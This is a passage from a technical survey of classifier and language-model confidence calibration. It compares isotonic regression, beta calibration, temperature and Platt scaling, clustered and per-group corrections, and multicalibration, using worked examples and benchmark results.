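|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
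| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.58 and 0.63 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.76 and 0.82 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.71 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each output is now the accuracy of its block. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that this makes the calibration error on the fitting data always zero, so only new data can show whether the correction worked. Fitting the correction on the model's training data is especially risky. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) points out that if a model ranks all its negative training items below all the positive ones, isotonic regression on those items outputs only 0 and 1.

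The fit is weakest at the ends of the scale. In the table, every confidence from 0.88 upward becomes 1 because all three answers in that range were right, but that would happen 51% of the time even if the true rate were 0.8. One wrong answer there would have an infinite log loss. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the common remedy of clipping the outputs slightly short of 0 and 1. A wrong answer then has a log loss of 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 13.8 with a cap of 0.999999, so the average loss can depend heavily on an arbitrary cap. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) instead inspects the end blocks and merges them with their neighbours where necessary.

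Venn-Abers calibration deals with the problem by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new item, once with the item counted as right and once as wrong. For a new answer at 0.95 in the example, the first fit gives p₁ = 1 and the second gives p₀ = 0.67. The usual formula, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), combines them into 0.75.

Isotonic regression never reverses the model's ranking, but it creates ties. Centred isotonic regression removes most of them by assigning each block's accuracy to the block's mean confidence and drawing straight lines between these points. The answers at 0.71, 0.76 and 0.82 then get 0.54, 0.66 and 0.78 instead of all getting 0.67. The method still outputs 0 and 1 at the ends.

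Ties make calibration easier to guarantee. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible number of distinct outputs for n yes-or-no labels grows as about 0.88·n^(2/3), and is 89 for 1,000 labels. Each output is therefore usually an average over a reasonable number of labels. The paper uses this result to prove that expected calibration error on new data from the same distribution approaches zero as n grows, whatever that distribution is.

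No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, which gives almost every score its own output. But the bound for isotonic regression shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/6) for n labels, so halving it takes more than 64 times as many labels.

### Beta calibration and the identity problem

Beta calibration adds one parameter to Platt scaling on logits. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, define it as

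q = σ(a·ln p − b·ln(1−p) + c), with a and b at least zero.

The beta calibration formula follows from assuming that the model's probabilities have a beta distribution within each class. A beta density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1), so the log of the ratio of two such densities contains only ln p, ln(1−p) and a constant. Ordinary logistic regression on ln p and −ln(1−p) fits all three parameters, which are the two coefficients and the intercept.

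In logit coordinates, the slope of the curve at p is a(1−p) + b·p, which changes smoothly from a near p = 0 to b near p = 1. If a = b, the curve is a straight line and the method is Platt scaling on logits. If c is also zero, it is temperature scaling.

Unequal values of a and b can correct one end of the scale and leave the other nearly unchanged. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 become 0.05 and 0.18, while 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.64 and 0.81. A Platt correction that produced the same two low values would change 0.95 only to 0.93.

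A negative a or b would make part of the curve fall. Kull and colleagues never saw this in their experiments, but they suggest fixing any negative value at zero and refitting. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) fits the logarithms of a and b instead, which keeps both positive. When both are positive, beta calibration preserves order and creates no ties, but it cannot follow a curve that falls or bends several times. In the earlier three-bin example, where accuracy dips in the middle, it does little better than Platt scaling.

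Kull and colleagues also show that Platt scaling on probabilities can miscalibrate a calibrated model, because no choice of parameters leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a calibrated model assigns each of the five probabilities below to the same number of items. The best fit has a = 6.10 and b = −3.05.

| Stated and true probability | After Platt scaling on probabilities | Error |
|---|---|---|
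| 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |

ECE rises from zero to 0.040, and log loss rises from 0.361 to 0.376. The correction also limits outputs, here to between 0.045 and 0.955. Platt scaling on logits avoids these problems because it can leave the probabilities unchanged, as can beta calibration with a = b = 1 and c = 0. The model already gives the true probabilities, so no other setting has a lower expected log loss.

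Correction can also make real models' predictions worse. Kull and colleagues tested seven kinds of classifier on 41 small and medium-sized datasets. For one version of AdaBoost, a boosting method that tends to give extreme probabilities, Platt scaling on probabilities had a higher log loss than no correction on 14 of the datasets, isotonic regression on 18, and beta calibration on only one. Beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling on probabilities for four of the seven classifiers and significantly worse for none.

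### A temperature for each bin

*Bin-wise Temperature Scaling (BTS)* (Ji, Jung and colleagues, 2019) divides the confidence scale into bins and fits a separate temperature in each. In its example, an image classifier on CIFAR-100 was underconfident at confidences below 0.4 and overconfident above that. A single temperature reduced ECE from 7.16% to 5.01% but worsened the underconfidence at low confidences. Fitting separate temperatures in up to 50 bins of roughly equal size reduced ECE to 2.97%.

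Separate temperatures for each confidence bin gave a lower ECE than a single temperature in 10 of 12 combinations of network and dataset with equal-width bins, and in 11 with equal-mass bins. Equal-width bins contain very few items at low confidence, which makes the temperatures there unstable. Equal-mass bins would split nearly identical high confidences among many bins, so Ji and colleagues put everything above 0.999 into one bin.

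They also added altered copies of the low-confidence calibration images, which reduced ECE further, to 1.74% for the network above. The calibration sets held 2,897 to 5,000 images, or 58 to 100 per bin on average. Ji and colleagues compared the method only with a single temperature, and only on ECE, so their results don't show whether it is better than beta calibration or isotonic regression.

Using separate temperatures for each confidence bin never changes the predicted class, but it can reverse the ranking of items on either side of a bin edge. Suppose a two-option task has T = 1 below 0.80 and T = 2 above it. An answer at 0.799 keeps its confidence, while one at 0.801 drops to 0.667. If all the calibration answers in a bin are correct, its fitted T moves towards zero and its outputs towards 1. This is more likely in a small bin than in the whole calibration set. In a two-option task,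 no temperature can correct a bin whose accuracy is below 0.5, because the chosen option's confidence can't fall below 0.5.

### Scaling followed by binning

Kumar and colleagues combine a fitted curve with bins to get outputs whose calibration an evaluator can measure. Their scaling-binning method splits the calibration set into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a simple curve, such as Platt's sigmoid.
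2. Apply the curve to the second part and choose bins that hold equal numbers of its outputs.
3. In each bin, average the curve's outputs on the third part. New items in the bin get this average.

Histogram binning would average the labels in the last step instead of the curve's outputs. Suppose a bin has 20 items and the curve's outputs are spread evenly from 0.84 to 0.88. The mean of those outputs has a standard error of about 0.003, whereas the mean of 20 labels has one of about 0.08. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε². For scaling-binning, the number is proportional to 1/ε² + B, ignoring logarithmic factors, so adding bins requires far fewer additional labels.

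With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. But its guarantee is only relative to the best curve in the chosen family. If no sigmoid is close to the true curve, averaging the fitted sigmoid's outputs within bins may not correct the difference. Where the fitted curve rises, the method never reverses the ranking of predictions, but it creates ties within bins and jumps between them.

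### What the CalArena benchmark found

CalArena, the broadest comparison of these methods, covers 1,791 model-dataset pairs, from medical images to tables of business data. Berta and colleagues rank corrections by how much they lower the Brier score on test data. They argue that a correction that uses only the model's outputs cannot reduce refinement loss, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. The score also penalizes corrections that destroy information.

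The table shows average improvements, multiplied by 100, on the binary tasks. Negative values mean the correction made the measure worse. The first three columns cover 832 pairings of tabular data with common models, and the last covers 13 pairings from computer vision.

| Correction | Brier score, tabular | ECE, tabular | Log loss, tabular | Brier score, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 3.17 |
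| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 3.39 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.30 | 1.10 | −16.19 | 2.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 1.81 | −16.22 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Histogram binning, equal width | 0.08 | 2.13 | −10.41 | 0.36 |
| Scaling-binning | −0.32 | 2.26 | 0.65 | 2.84 |
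| Histogram binning, equal mass | −0.44 | 2.44 | −12.52 | 2.60 |

On the tabular tasks, histogram binning with equal-mass bins had the best ECE of all the methods in the benchmark but the worst Brier score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Berta and colleagues explain that binned ECE ignores refinement loss and favours corrections that use bins.

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but raised log loss by 0.16 on average, most likely because some of its outputs were at or near 0 or 1. Centring did not prevent this, but Venn-Abers calibration did, with an improvement of 1.62 in the table's units.

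The average differences in Brier score are small compared with the variation between datasets, so Berta and colleagues rely mainly on win rates, the share of competing methods that a correction beats on each task. The smooth logistic maps had the highest average win rates on binary tasks, led by beta calibration, Platt scaling on logits and quadratic scaling, which adds a z² term to Platt's line. A smooth spline, a flexible curve with a penalty on bending, came fourth. On the common tabular models, though, even the best win rate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no correction, so the choice among methods that did no harm mattered little.

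The advantage of smooth maps is less consistent in the vision tasks, where isotonic regression improved the Brier score more than temperature scaling did. The 13 vision pairings come from only three datasets. The benchmark also used fixed settings for every method, included no language models and did not test separate temperatures per bin.

With more than two classes, one can fit a binary map for each class and rescale the outputs to add up to 1. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Berta and colleagues found that every such method they tried made the model worse, except Platt scaling on logits, and a single temperature did better than Platt scaling. This problem does not arise when only the confidence in the chosen answer matters, because that answer is either right or wrong.

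### Flexibility, noise and shared scores

A more flexible map can follow the true curve more closely, but it also follows more of the noise in the calibration set. The earlier formula for average chance ECE also gives a rough estimate of this noise error, with the number of fitted parameters in place of the number of bins. At confidences near 0.8, the results are:

| Correction | Fitted numbers | Noise error with 1,000 labels | Labels for a noise error of 0.02 |
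|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.010 | 260 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 2 | 0.014 | 510 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 0.018 | 770 |
| Histogram binning, 10 bins | 10 | 0.032 | 2,600 |
| Histogram binning, 50 bins | 50 | 0.072 | 12,800 |

With 1,000 labels, moving from Platt scaling on logits to beta calibration adds only about 0.004 of noise error, so even a slight bend in the true curve can justify the change. Using ten bins is worthwhile only if a smooth map would miss the curve by a few hundredths. Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters because the number of blocks depends on the data. In Kull and colleagues' experiments, it tended to rank better on log loss as datasets grew, for all seven kinds of classifier.

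The number of parameters matters less if a penalty keeps them from fitting noise. In CalArena's multiclass tasks, matrix scaling with a penalty suited to the sample size and number of classes had the best average win rate. Without the penalty, matrix scaling hardly improved on one temperature.

Sometimes the model needs no correction. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) found that a well-tuned random forest did as well as or better than leading calibration methods.

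For most errors that vary only with confidence, the evidence favours starting with beta calibration or Platt scaling on logits. Isotonic regression is reasonable with several thousand labels and some protection against outputs of 0 and 1. Binning is most useful when someone must verify the calibration of each output and the loss in discrimination is acceptable.

None of these maps can give different corrections to groups that share a score, such as the chemistry and history answers at 0.80, however many labels or parameters they use. Maps that give different scores the same output can also create this problem. Suppose the answers at 0.82 and 0.88 in the earlier binning example came from two different groups. Histogram binning with a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 would give both groups 0.85, and no later correction based on that output alone could tell them apart.

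## Separate corrections for known groups and learned clusters

In the earlier chemistry and history example, using a separate temperature for each subject calibrates both, which no correction based only on the score can do. A temperature of 0.63 raises confidence in the chemistry answers from 0.80 to their true accuracy of 0.90, and a temperature of 3.42 lowers confidence in the history answers from 0.80 to their true accuracy of 0.60.

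Separate corrections depend on the group as well as on confidence. With unlimited labels, using the group can't make the correction worse, because the same map could still be fitted to every group. But each map is fitted only to its own group's items, so the correction can get worse when labels are few.

### One map per group

The direct method is to split the calibration set by group, fit a temperature or a Platt map to each part, and use each new item's group label to choose its map. Khan and Misri fitted separate temperatures for Laya this way. A Platt map on logits works better when a group's errors include a shift, or when its accuracy in a two-option task is below 0.5, because no temperature can lower confidence in the predicted option below 0.5.

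Separate maps can change the order of items from different groups. With the two temperatures above, a chemistry answer at 0.75 rises to 0.85, while a history answer at 0.85 falls to 0.62.

Separate corrections are noisier because each is fitted to fewer labels. If 1,000 labels are split equally among ten groups, each fit has 100. By the earlier rough formula, the noise error near a confidence of 0.8 rises from 0.010 to 0.032 for a temperature and from 0.014 to 0.045 for Platt scaling.

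A short calculation shows when a separate shift is worth this cost. Suppose that after the global correction, a group's logits are all still wrong by δ. Near a confidence q, leaving the error in place costs about ½·q(1−q)·δ² in log loss per item. Fitting a shift on n labels removes that error but adds about 1/(2n) through noise. The signed gap is about q(1−q)·δ, so the shift lowers expected log loss only if

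|signed gap| > √(q(1−q)/n).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the group's accuracy. At a confidence of 0.8, it is 0.08 for 25 labels, 0.04 for 100 and 0.019 for 450. Correcting a gap smaller than this standard error makes calibration worse on average.

The number of wrong answers matters too. If a group's true accuracy is 97%, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 50 labelled items contains no wrong answers, and fitting to that sample would drive the temperature towards zero.

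Separate maps also leave variation within a group uncorrected. An item that belongs to two groups can get a different corrected probability from each group's map, which is a problem for multicalibration.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one map for everyone and one map per group. The more data a group has, the further its map can differ from the shared one.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, use a simple version to correct forecasts from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. They fit a Platt slope and intercept on the logits of all past questions, fit another pair for each source, and mix the two:

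parameters used = (1 − w)·global parameters + w·the source's own parameters, with w = n/(n + 50).

A source with 25 past questions gets a weight of 25/75, or 0.33, on its own parameters. With 450 questions, the weight is 450/500, or 0.90. The next table applies the formula to an invented source whose own fit has a slope of 1.2 and an intercept of 0.6, while the global fit has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.

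| Past questions | Weight on own fit | Slope | Intercept | A forecast of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 450 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The number 50 is fixed rather than estimated from the data. In principle, it should be small when groups differ a lot and large when they differ little.

Tiwari and colleagues built this correction to create a fair baseline for language models, and they don't compare it with a purely global Platt fit. Their closest evidence is on how to weight each forecaster when combining an outside forecast with those of four language models. Across 4,974 questions, using separate weights for each source instead of shared ones lowered the Brier score from 0.0743 to 0.0732 (95% interval for the difference 0.0003 to 0.0019). They also prove that, before sampling noise, the gain from separate weights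 is an average of the squared differences between each source's best weight and the shared one, so halving those differences cuts the gain to a quarter.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, shares more between the groups. He corrects the forecasts of a language-model agent on questions from nine sources with

logit(q) = a·logit(p) + b + δ_s.

All sources share the slope a and intercept b, and each source s has its own offset δ_s. The fit minimises log loss plus a penalty λ·Σ δ_s², with λ = 1, so an offset moves away from zero only as far as the reduction in log loss outweighs the added penalty.

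This penalty acts much like the formula n/(n + 50). If the log loss is a sum over items, and a and b are held fixed, the penalty multiplies a source's unpenalised offset by about

n / (n + 2λ/(q(1−q))).

For forecasts near 0.7, the constant is 9.5 instead of 50. A source with 25 items keeps 72% of its own offset, and one with 450 keeps 98%. If the loss is an average over items rather than a sum, the constant grows in proportion to the size of the calibration set, and the same λ shrinks the offsets almost to zero. Anyone reporting such a penalty should specify whether the loss is a sum or an average.

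Murphy made this correction because the model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database. But an offset doesn't suit this problem. Suppose forecasts of 0.90 in one source come true 80% of the time, and an equal number of forecasts of 0.10 come true 20% of the time. The forecasts are too extreme on both sides, so by symmetry the best offset is zero, while a slope of 0.63 would remove the error. An offset helps only when a source's forecasts are too high or too low on the whole, which can happen if most of them lie on one side of 0.5. Giving each source its own shrunken slope, as Tiwari and colleagues do, covers both cases.

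Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, 100·(1 − √Brier score). In preliminary tests on the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 0.72 points when the agent saw the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 when it did not. With the offsets, the gains were 0.98 and 1.80. The offsets therefore added about 0.3 points, which would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.088 at an index of 70. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, calibration gave no overall gain that he could distinguish from noise.

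Even these figures may be optimistic. Many questions had several resolution dates, so the 200 database questions produced 591 outcomes. In his main calibration tests, Murphy left out only one forecast at a time, so the other dates of the same question stayed in the fitting data.

### When the group label is missing or off limits

Both approaches need the group label of every new item. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, reject per-group correction for many uses because nobody knows the groups of new examples at prediction time. For example, a team may have labelled the topic of every calibration question by hand, but the live system receives only the question.

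If a second model can estimate the probability of each group, a practitioner can average the group maps, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a question has a confidence of 0.80, and a topic classifier gives it a 70% probability of being chemistry and 30% of being history. If the chemistry map corrects 0.80 to 0.90 and the history map corrects it to 0.60, the corrected confidence is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81. This works only if the topic probabilities are calibrated.

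The law sometimes restricts the use of a group label even when it is available. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Fitting separate Platt maps for men and women in a hiring test appears to be an adjustment of this kind. An organisation may still be able to measure error by group where it cannot correct by group. Using learned clusters instead of the label does not necessarily avoid the restriction, because a cluster can correlate strongly with a protected attribute.

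### Neighbourhoods and clusters

When the groups aren't specified in advance, an algorithm can look for them among the items. Luo and colleagues proposed an early version that doesn't use fixed groups. For each new item, their method weights the calibration items in the same confidence bin by their similarity to the new item, measured with features from a neural network. The weighted accuracy of these neighbours becomes the new item's confidence. A very wide neighbourhood makes the method equivalent to ordinary histogram binning, while a very narrow one gives the new item the outcome of its nearest neighbour.

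They also used neighbourhoods to measure error. In the best-calibrated confidence bin of an ImageNet classifier, mean confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.006, but the average gap within neighbourhoods was 0.041. Some of that difference must be noise, since each neighbourhood effectively averages over fewer images. The correction takes a lot of computation, because each prediction may require a search through the calibration set.

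Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, replace the neighbourhoods with a few stored clusters:

1. Describe each item by a vector, such as a network's activations or the contribution of each input feature to the prediction.
2. Group the calibration vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, using four clusters by default.
3. Fit one global map, then one map per cluster. Every item counts towards every cluster, but more towards nearer ones, and a penalty keeps each cluster's parameters close to the global ones.
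4. For a new item, average the outputs of the cluster maps, again with more weight on the nearer clusters.

The tests used six tabular datasets, mostly medical, with boosted-tree models of six sizes and five random splits. The calibration error in the table is the root mean square of the gaps in equal-mass bins.

| Correction | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3756 | 0.1104 | 0.130 |
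| One temperature | 0.3456 | 0.1077 | 0.122 |
| One Platt map | 0.2998 | 0.0898 | 0.026 |
| Platt maps for clusters | 0.2983 | 0.0897 | 0.027 |

Replacing one temperature with one Platt map lowered log loss about thirty times as much as adding clusters did. Compared with the best global map for each dataset and model size, clustering lowered log loss by 0.49% on average (95% interval 0.29% to 0.68%) and raised calibration error by 4.6%. Clustering had the lower log loss in all 36 pairings, but Lavi and colleagues chose the best of nine clustered versions and the best of only three global ones.

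The effect is small partly because the weighting formula blends the clusters' maps heavily, even when the clusters are distinct. An item's weight for each cluster is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the cosine distance from the item to the cluster's centre. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. If an item is exactly at the centre of its own cluster and the three other centres are at right angles to it, its own cluster has a weight of 1/(1 + 3e⁻¹), or 0.48. More than half of the item's correction therefore comes from the other clusters. With ten clusters, the weight drops to 0.23.

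Shrinkage towards the global map was essential. On two of the datasets, clustering improved on the best global map by only 0.12% and 0.16%, while removing shrinkage raised log loss by 1.29%. One cluster in a stroke dataset consisted mainly of patients aged 13 to 29 and had a stroke rate of 0.0%. Without shrinkage, a Platt map fitted to that cluster alone would be based on almost no strokes and would push every risk towards zero.

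Clustering gave mixed results on images and text. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the log loss of vector scaling from 1.626 to 1.616 but raised that of temperature scaling from 1.642 to 1.679. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered the log loss of a Platt map from 0.328 to 0.327, while separate Platt maps for each confidence bin lowered it to 0.300 and cut calibration error from 0.072 to 0.013. The main error on IMDB evidently varied with confidence, so correcting each confidence bin worked better than correcting each cluster.

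Lavi and colleagues argue that ECE is a poor way to judge corrections like theirs. In their example, two equally common groups have true rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives everyone 0.5. Pooled ECE is zero because the two groups' errors cancel. Changing the outputs to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers log loss from 0.693 to 0.632 but raises pooled ECE to 0.10. Within each group, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so macro-ECE would show the improvement.

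### Clusters in automated code revision

The largest comparison of global and local Platt scaling comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*. They tested 14 open language models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on three tasks:

| Task | Items for fitting | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing ordinary bugs | 1,917 | 777 |
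| Fixing security vulnerabilities | 1,615 | 1,041 |
| Revising code after a reviewer's comment | 1,917 | 900 |

They judged correctness in three ways. Exact match required the revision to be identical to the reference solution, apart from spacing. Edit progress required only that the revision bring the code closer to that solution. For vulnerabilities, a revision could also count as correct if it passed a code-analysis tool's checks.

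A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, it writes, so a confidence score for the whole revision must combine many probabilities. Two common scores average over all tokens, one with a geometric mean and one with an arithmetic mean. Because most of a revision copies existing code, Lin and colleagues added three scores that focus on the least certain tokens. The simplest, the lowest probability of any token, gave the best results overall.

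#### The collapse of the global map

With the two averaged scores, global Platt scaling often gave nearly the same output for every revision. To detect this, Lin and colleagues count how many of ten equal-width confidence bins contain at least one output, which they call bin coverage. Over all models, tasks and criteria, the outputs fell in a single bin in 67 of 168 fits with the averaged scores, but in only 8 of 252 with the three new scores. All 8 were for vulnerability fixes judged by the checks. A nearly constant output cannot help anyone decide which items to trust, even if its ECE is low, as with the earlier spam filter that always gave 0.6.

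The collapse reflects the fitting procedure more than the limits of a global map. Lin and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the scores rather than to their logits, with a penalty on large slopes. For most models, the average scores of right and wrong revisions differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the logit by 2 across a gap of 0.02 requires a slope of 100. Under scikit-learn's default settings, for example, that slope would add a penalty of 5,000, while a constant output of 0.5 on 1,917 items has a total log loss of only 1,329. A nearly flat curve then has the lower penalized loss.

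The averaged scores contained useful information, since they ranked right revisions above wrong ones slightly better than the new scores did on reviewers' comments. Converting the averaged scores to logits or stretching their range before the fit might have prevented many of the collapses.

#### Local Platt scaling

The local version fits a separate Platt map to each cluster of similar revisions:

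1. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters turns the task and the proposed revision into a vector, which a second algorithm reduces to 20 numbers. The uncorrected confidence is the twenty-first.
2. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds dense regions among the fitting items and marks isolated items as outliers.
3. Each cluster gets its own Platt map.
4. A new revision joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour. If that neighbour is an outlier, the revision gets either the global map or no correction at all.

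With the lowest-token score, the method found 3 to 13 clusters. For this score, the table shows averages over the models, with the global result before the local one. The row for security checks leaves out two models whose global map collapsed.

| Task and criterion | ECE | Brier score | Bins covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match | 0.052 → 0.034 | 0.166 → 0.161 | 7.6 → 7.6 |
| Bugs, edit progress | 0.059 → 0.039 | 0.206 → 0.204 | 7.4 → 7.9 |
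| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.163 → 0.163 | 4.7 → 4.9 |
| Vulnerabilities, checks passed | 0.044 → 0.033 | 0.228 → 0.222 | 3.0 → 4.3 |
| Reviewers' comments, exact match | 0.154 → 0.115 | 0.195 → 0.193 | 5.4 → 7.8 |
| Reviewers' comments, edit progress | 0.185 → 0.104 | 0.230 → 0.211 | 5.7 → 7.4 |

Local scaling also removed all eight collapses that occurred with the new scores. Lin and colleagues did not try it on the averaged scores, where most collapses happened.

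For bugs and vulnerabilities, little error remained to correct. On the bug-fixing test set, even a perfectly calibrated model with a similar spread of confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.03 by chance. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the global map for these two tasks unless the lowest possible error is critical, because the local version must run the embedding model on every revision.

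The small improvements are hard to trust because of how the researchers chose the cluster settings. They searched 60 combinations of minimum cluster size, density requirement and treatment of outliers, and report results for the one with the best calibration measures. They apparently chose it on the test data, since they name no separate validation set and a later experiment searches for settings on portions of the test set. The best of 60 combinations will look better than the global map partly by luck. With the lowest-token score, local scaling raised ECE in only 2 of 82 comparisons.

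#### Why reviewers' comments were different

The improvement on reviewers' comments is probably too large to come from lucky settings, at least when measured by edit progress, where the Brier score also fell clearly. But differences between clusters may not be the main cause, because the fitting items came from a large public dataset cleaned by a language model, while the test items came from a small hand-curated benchmark that a language model had reworded.

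The results for CodeLlama-70B suggest that the fitting and test sets differed greatly. With an averaged score, the model's global Platt map gave confidences of at most about 0.24 for exact match, yet 52% of its test revisions were right. A Platt map makes mean confidence equal to accuracy on the fitting items, so the model must have been right far less often on those items. Most of the ECE of 0.31 therefore came from a change in overall accuracy between the two datasets, which would leave any map fitted on the first miscalibrated on the second.

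On reviewers' comments, the best setting left outliers uncorrected in 24 of 28 cases, so part of the benefit of local scaling probably came from not applying the fitted maps to unfamiliar items.

#### Temperature scaling in the same study

Lin and colleagues also replaced the Platt maps with temperatures for two models per task. They report that ECE on bug fixing was up to 0.18 higher with temperatures than with Platt maps. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B and exact match, ECE was 0.22 with one temperature and 0.04 with one Platt map. Because the comparison is with Platt scaling, it does not show that temperature scaling was worse than no correction.

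Temperature scaling is a poor fit for the lowest-token score, which is the probability of a revision's least certain token. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but there is no reason to expect half of the revisions with that score to be correct.

On reviewers' comments, however, one temperature often gave a lower ECE than one Platt map. For CodeLlama-70B and exact match, ECE was 0.09 with the temperature and 0.21 with the Platt map. This is consistent with the change in accuracy between the datasets, since Platt scaling learns a shift from the fitting items that would be wrong for the test items, while temperature scaling has no shift.

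For two models, Lin and colleagues found that 20% to 40% of the test items, or 180 to 360 revisions, were enough to choose good cluster settings. With that many new labels, one should first refit a single Platt map. This would directly correct for the change in overall accuracy, and the remaining error would show whether clusters were worth adding.

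## Multicalibration for many or overlapping groups

Fitting a separate correction to each group works when every item belongs to exactly one group. Many useful groups overlap, however. A German question about a contract is both a contract question and a German question. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, all at a confidence of 0.70:

| | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| German contract questions | 100 | 0.40 |
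| Other contract questions | 100 | 0.60 |
| Other German questions | 100 | 0.70 |
| All other questions | 100 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is 0.50 across all contract questions and 0.55 across all German questions, so for a German contract question, the contract map gives 0.50 and the German map gives 0.55. Accuracy on German contract questions is 0.40, so any average of the two is too high.

Applying the two corrections in turn doesn't work either. After the contract correction, the German questions have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55, so the German correction lowers each of their confidences by 0.05. This reduces the mean confidence of the contract questions to 0.475, below their accuracy of 0.50. A separate map for every combination of groups would solve the problem here, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large.

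### The definition

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about cases such as a lender giving every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the community but harm the members who are well able to repay. Multicalibration can require accurate predictions for those members too, if data available to the lender can identify them.

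A model f is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group g in the collection and every confidence v,

|E[Y | f(X) = v, X in g] − v| ≤ α.

The definition of multicalibration exempts up to a share α of each group's items, because a cell with almost no items has too little data to measure accuracy. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is the whole population. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires only that each group's mean confidence match its accuracy.

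Multicalibration requires calibration within each listed group but not within overlaps that aren't listed, so opposite errors inside a group can still cancel, as in the earlier example with three kinds of item.

### The algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with a prediction of 0.5 for every item. To correct an existing model, one starts from its confidences instead. The algorithm then works as follows:

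1. Divide the confidence scale into narrow bins.
2. For each group and bin, find the cell of items that belong to both. Skip cells that are very small.
3. Compare the cell's accuracy with its mean confidence. If they differ by no more than α, move on.
4. Otherwise, add the difference to the confidence of every item in the cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
5. Sort the items into bins again by their new confidences, and repeat until every cell passes. Then replace each confidence with the mean of its bin.

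The stored list of updates is the correction. A new item goes through the list in order, and each update changes the item's confidence if the item belongs to that update's group and bin.

With α = 0.05, the example needs three updates:

| | Start | Contracts at 0.70 | German at 0.50 | Contracts at 0.50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German contract questions | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
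| Other contract questions | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Other German questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All other questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.2500 | 0.2300 | 0.2275 | 0.2250 | |

The first update lowers the confidence on all contract questions to 0.50, their accuracy as a group. The only German questions now at 0.50 are the German contract questions. Only 40% of those are answered correctly, so the second update lowers their confidence to 0.40. The only contract questions still at 0.50 are then the non-German ones, whose accuracy is 0.60. The cell of contract questions at 0.50, which passed after the first update, now fails, so the third update raises its confidence to 0.60.

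### Why it stops

Correcting one cell can spoil another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks the total squared distance between the confidences f and the true probabilities p. Take a cell of m items whose accuracy exceeds its mean confidence by d, so that Σ(p − f) = m·d. Adding d to every confidence changes the total by

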